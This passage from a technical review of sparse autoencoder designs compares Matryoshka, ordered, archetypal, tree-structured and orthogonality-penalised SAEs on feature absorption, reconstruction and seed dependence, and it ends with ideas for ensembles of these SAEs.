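An extra loss term, common to many SAE designs, helps revive dead latents. In the main experiment, the nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder runs once, and a BatchTopK rule chooses the active latents from the whole dictionary. The first 2,048 latents affect the errors of all five dictionaries, while the last 34,816 affect only the error of the largest. The early latents therefore have to capture common, general features, and later latents can add detail.

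The earlier example of absorption shows why this protects a parent feature. The parent $p$ occurs alone on 20 percent of inputs and together with its child $c$ on 5 percent. Suppose an SAE has two latents, the first of which represents the parent. The smaller nested dictionary contains only that latent, and the larger one contains both.

| | Average error, first latent only | Average error, both latents | Average L1 |
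|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful SAE | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing SAE | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |

In the faithful SAE, the first latent returns $p$ whenever the parent is present, so the smaller dictionary misses only $c$, on the 5 percent of inputs where the child is present. In the absorbing SAE, the first latent stays at zero on those inputs, so the smaller dictionary misses both $p$ and $c$. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by 0.003 but increase the total error by 0.05. Putting the child's latent first would be worse still, because the smaller dictionary's error would be at least 0.20.

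The protection works only if one of the nested dictionaries contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If both latents lie between positions 14,337 and 30,720, for example, no boundary separates them and training still favors absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing new boundaries at random for each batch, but the results were similar or slightly worse.

### What Matryoshka SAEs gain and lose

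On artificial data with a known hierarchy of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when their child features were present, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on. Similarly, on the small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also a latent for female names that fired on both.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

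| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about nine-tenths, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. At higher L0 values, Gemma predicted text about equally well using either SAE's reconstruction. Training took about 50 percent longer with five nested dictionaries.

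Matryoshka SAEs also seem less likely to fuse features. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of two SAEs of the same width. Four meta-latents per direction explained 55 percent of the variance for the BatchTopK SAE and 42 percent for the Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka latents had fewer parts in common.

The design itself seems to make reconstruction somewhat worse. In a shorter experiment, Bussmann and colleagues weighted each dictionary's error by the number of latents it added, which emphasized the full dictionary more. Gemma's predictions then became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but predictions and interpretability scores got considerably worse. The small inner dictionaries also cause hedging.

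Matryoshka SAEs learn better parent latents, but this doesn't mean they cover more features. Bussmann and colleagues tested coverage on a small model trained on chess games, where researchers can list features of the board in advance. Matryoshka SAEs matched about as many of these features as other designs did at a low L0, and slightly fewer at a high one. They also recovered few of the true features in the harder *Sanity Checks* test. Their main benefit is that their latents for general concepts have fewer gaps.

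Matryoshka sparse autoencoders don't solve seed dependence either. Nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Comparing designs with SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Among the Gemma SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka design did best on five of eight measures: absorption, single-latent concept detection, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no longer the best on these measures.

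The designs ranked very differently by reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved Gemma's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. (Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.) A researcher who chose a design by reconstruction alone would have rejected the one with the least absorption.

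ReLU SAEs were worst on several measures, but those with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent. No design or L0 was best on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

After Chanin's audit, two of Matryoshka's five wins, on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, are only weak evidence in its favor. The gap in absorption, 0.49 versus 0.05, is probably too large to be noise. Chanin also found that Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs could be distinguished throughout training by their scores on the 113-dataset version of concept detection.

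Smaller differences are much less reliable. Chanin's audit compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, and trained each with three seeds. On several tests, including SAEBench's standard version of single-latent concept detection, a different SAE scored best with each seed. A slight improvement based on one training run per design may therefore be noise.

The results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents professions less well.

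### Other constraints on a single SAE

#### Ordered latents

Matryoshka SAEs fix the order of groups of latents, but the latents within a group are interchangeable. To reduce seed dependence, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the idea by ending a nested dictionary at every latent. They argue that the SAE recovers the true directions in order of frequency if those directions are sufficiently distinct and the SAE reaches the lowest possible loss.

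On artificial data with 100 known directions, ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true directions, compared with about 0.50 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.48 for TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed better between seeds on the order of their latents than Matryoshka SAEs did, but their directions agreed less on average. Their directions were more stable only when Wang and colleagues compared just the first 1,000 to 2,000 latents, roughly. The method may therefore help with common features, but rare ones are the most likely to differ between runs.

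#### Archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from cluster centres in the data, are also meant to reduce seed dependence. On images, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports separate latents for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, a finer division than an ordinary TopK SAE produced. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction, and Brzozowski and Chung's experiments cast doubt on the method's stability.

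#### Tree-structured SAEs

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, address absorption by building parents and children into the SAE. The training process assigns some latents to a parent and sets such a latent to zero unless its parent fires:

$$c_{\text{child}}^{*} = \begin{cases} c_{\text{child}} & \text{if } c_{\text{parent}}^{*} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "short" were a child of "starts with S", its latent could fire only when the parent's latent also fired. Training also moves dead child latents to other parents, favouring parents that fire often or leave large errors. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. However, they had more dead latents.

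The rule ensures that the parent fires, but the firing may be meaningless. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Based on firing alone, a latent for political words looked like its child. The researchers therefore also check whether the parent's direction contributes to the child's concept, and some pairs in their trees still fail.

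#### Orthogonality penalties

Another approach is to penalise latents that point in similar directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a term that depends on each latent's closest neighbour in the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(\max_{j \ne i}\, \cos(f_i, f_j)\Big)^2$$

To save computing time, the penalty covers only pairs of latents within random blocks of about 8,000. In the earlier example of absorption, the child's direction was $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent's. Separate directions for $p$ and $c$ have a similarity of zero and avoid the penalty. The penalty also discourages fused latents such as "blue square", which resemble other latents for blue things and for squares.

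Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs on layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B: explained variance | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: explained variance | Llama 3 8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.704 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |

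OrtSAE removed about half or slightly more of BatchTopK's absorption, with almost no loss of explained variance. Matryoshka removed most of the absorption but lost more reconstruction quality. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports further improvements from combining OrtSAE's penalty on latents' directions with a penalty on how the latents fire.

Korznikov and colleagues also say that OrtSAE finds 9 percent more distinct features. They counted a latent as unique if its similarity to every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. By this measure, 9 percent of OrtSAE's latents were unique when compared with a BatchTopK SAE, and 1.5 percent of the BatchTopK SAE's latents were unique when compared with OrtSAE. But nearly all random directions would also count as unique, because in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions the closest of 65,536 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.09. A penalty that pushes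 latents apart can therefore raise the count without finding anything new in the model. If some of the model's own features have similar directions, the penalty could also push their latents away from the correct directions.

### Ensembles of better SAEs

The papers on Matryoshka, ordered, tree-structured and orthogonality-penalised SAEs don't appear to test ensembles of these SAEs. Gadgil and colleagues combined ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues pooled only TopK SAEs.

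One of Bussmann and colleagues' experiments comes close to boosting within a single SAE. In a standard Matryoshka SAE, the errors of the larger dictionaries also influence how the early latents train. The experiment blocked that influence, so each new group of latents learned only to reduce the error left by the groups before it. Unlike in boosting, all the groups trained at the same time and their encoders read the original activation. At a low L0, absorption was lower than in the standard version, but Gemma's predictions and concept detection got worse.

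This suggests starting boosting with a smaller SAE. In Gadgil and colleagues' ensembles, every SAE had about 16,000 latents, more than enough for the first one to split and absorb general features. An ensemble that started with about 2,000 latents and used larger SAEs later might keep more of its parent latents. However, the small first SAE would probably suffer from hedging, and the next SAE would have to learn its mistakes as part of the training target.

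The early latents in a Matryoshka SAE fire most often, and latents that fire often tend to be the most reproducible. Choosing the most reproducible latents overall from a pool of these SAEs could therefore fill the dictionary with general concepts and leave too little room for specific ones. Selecting a fixed number from each nested group would avoid this and also preserve the order the design depends on.
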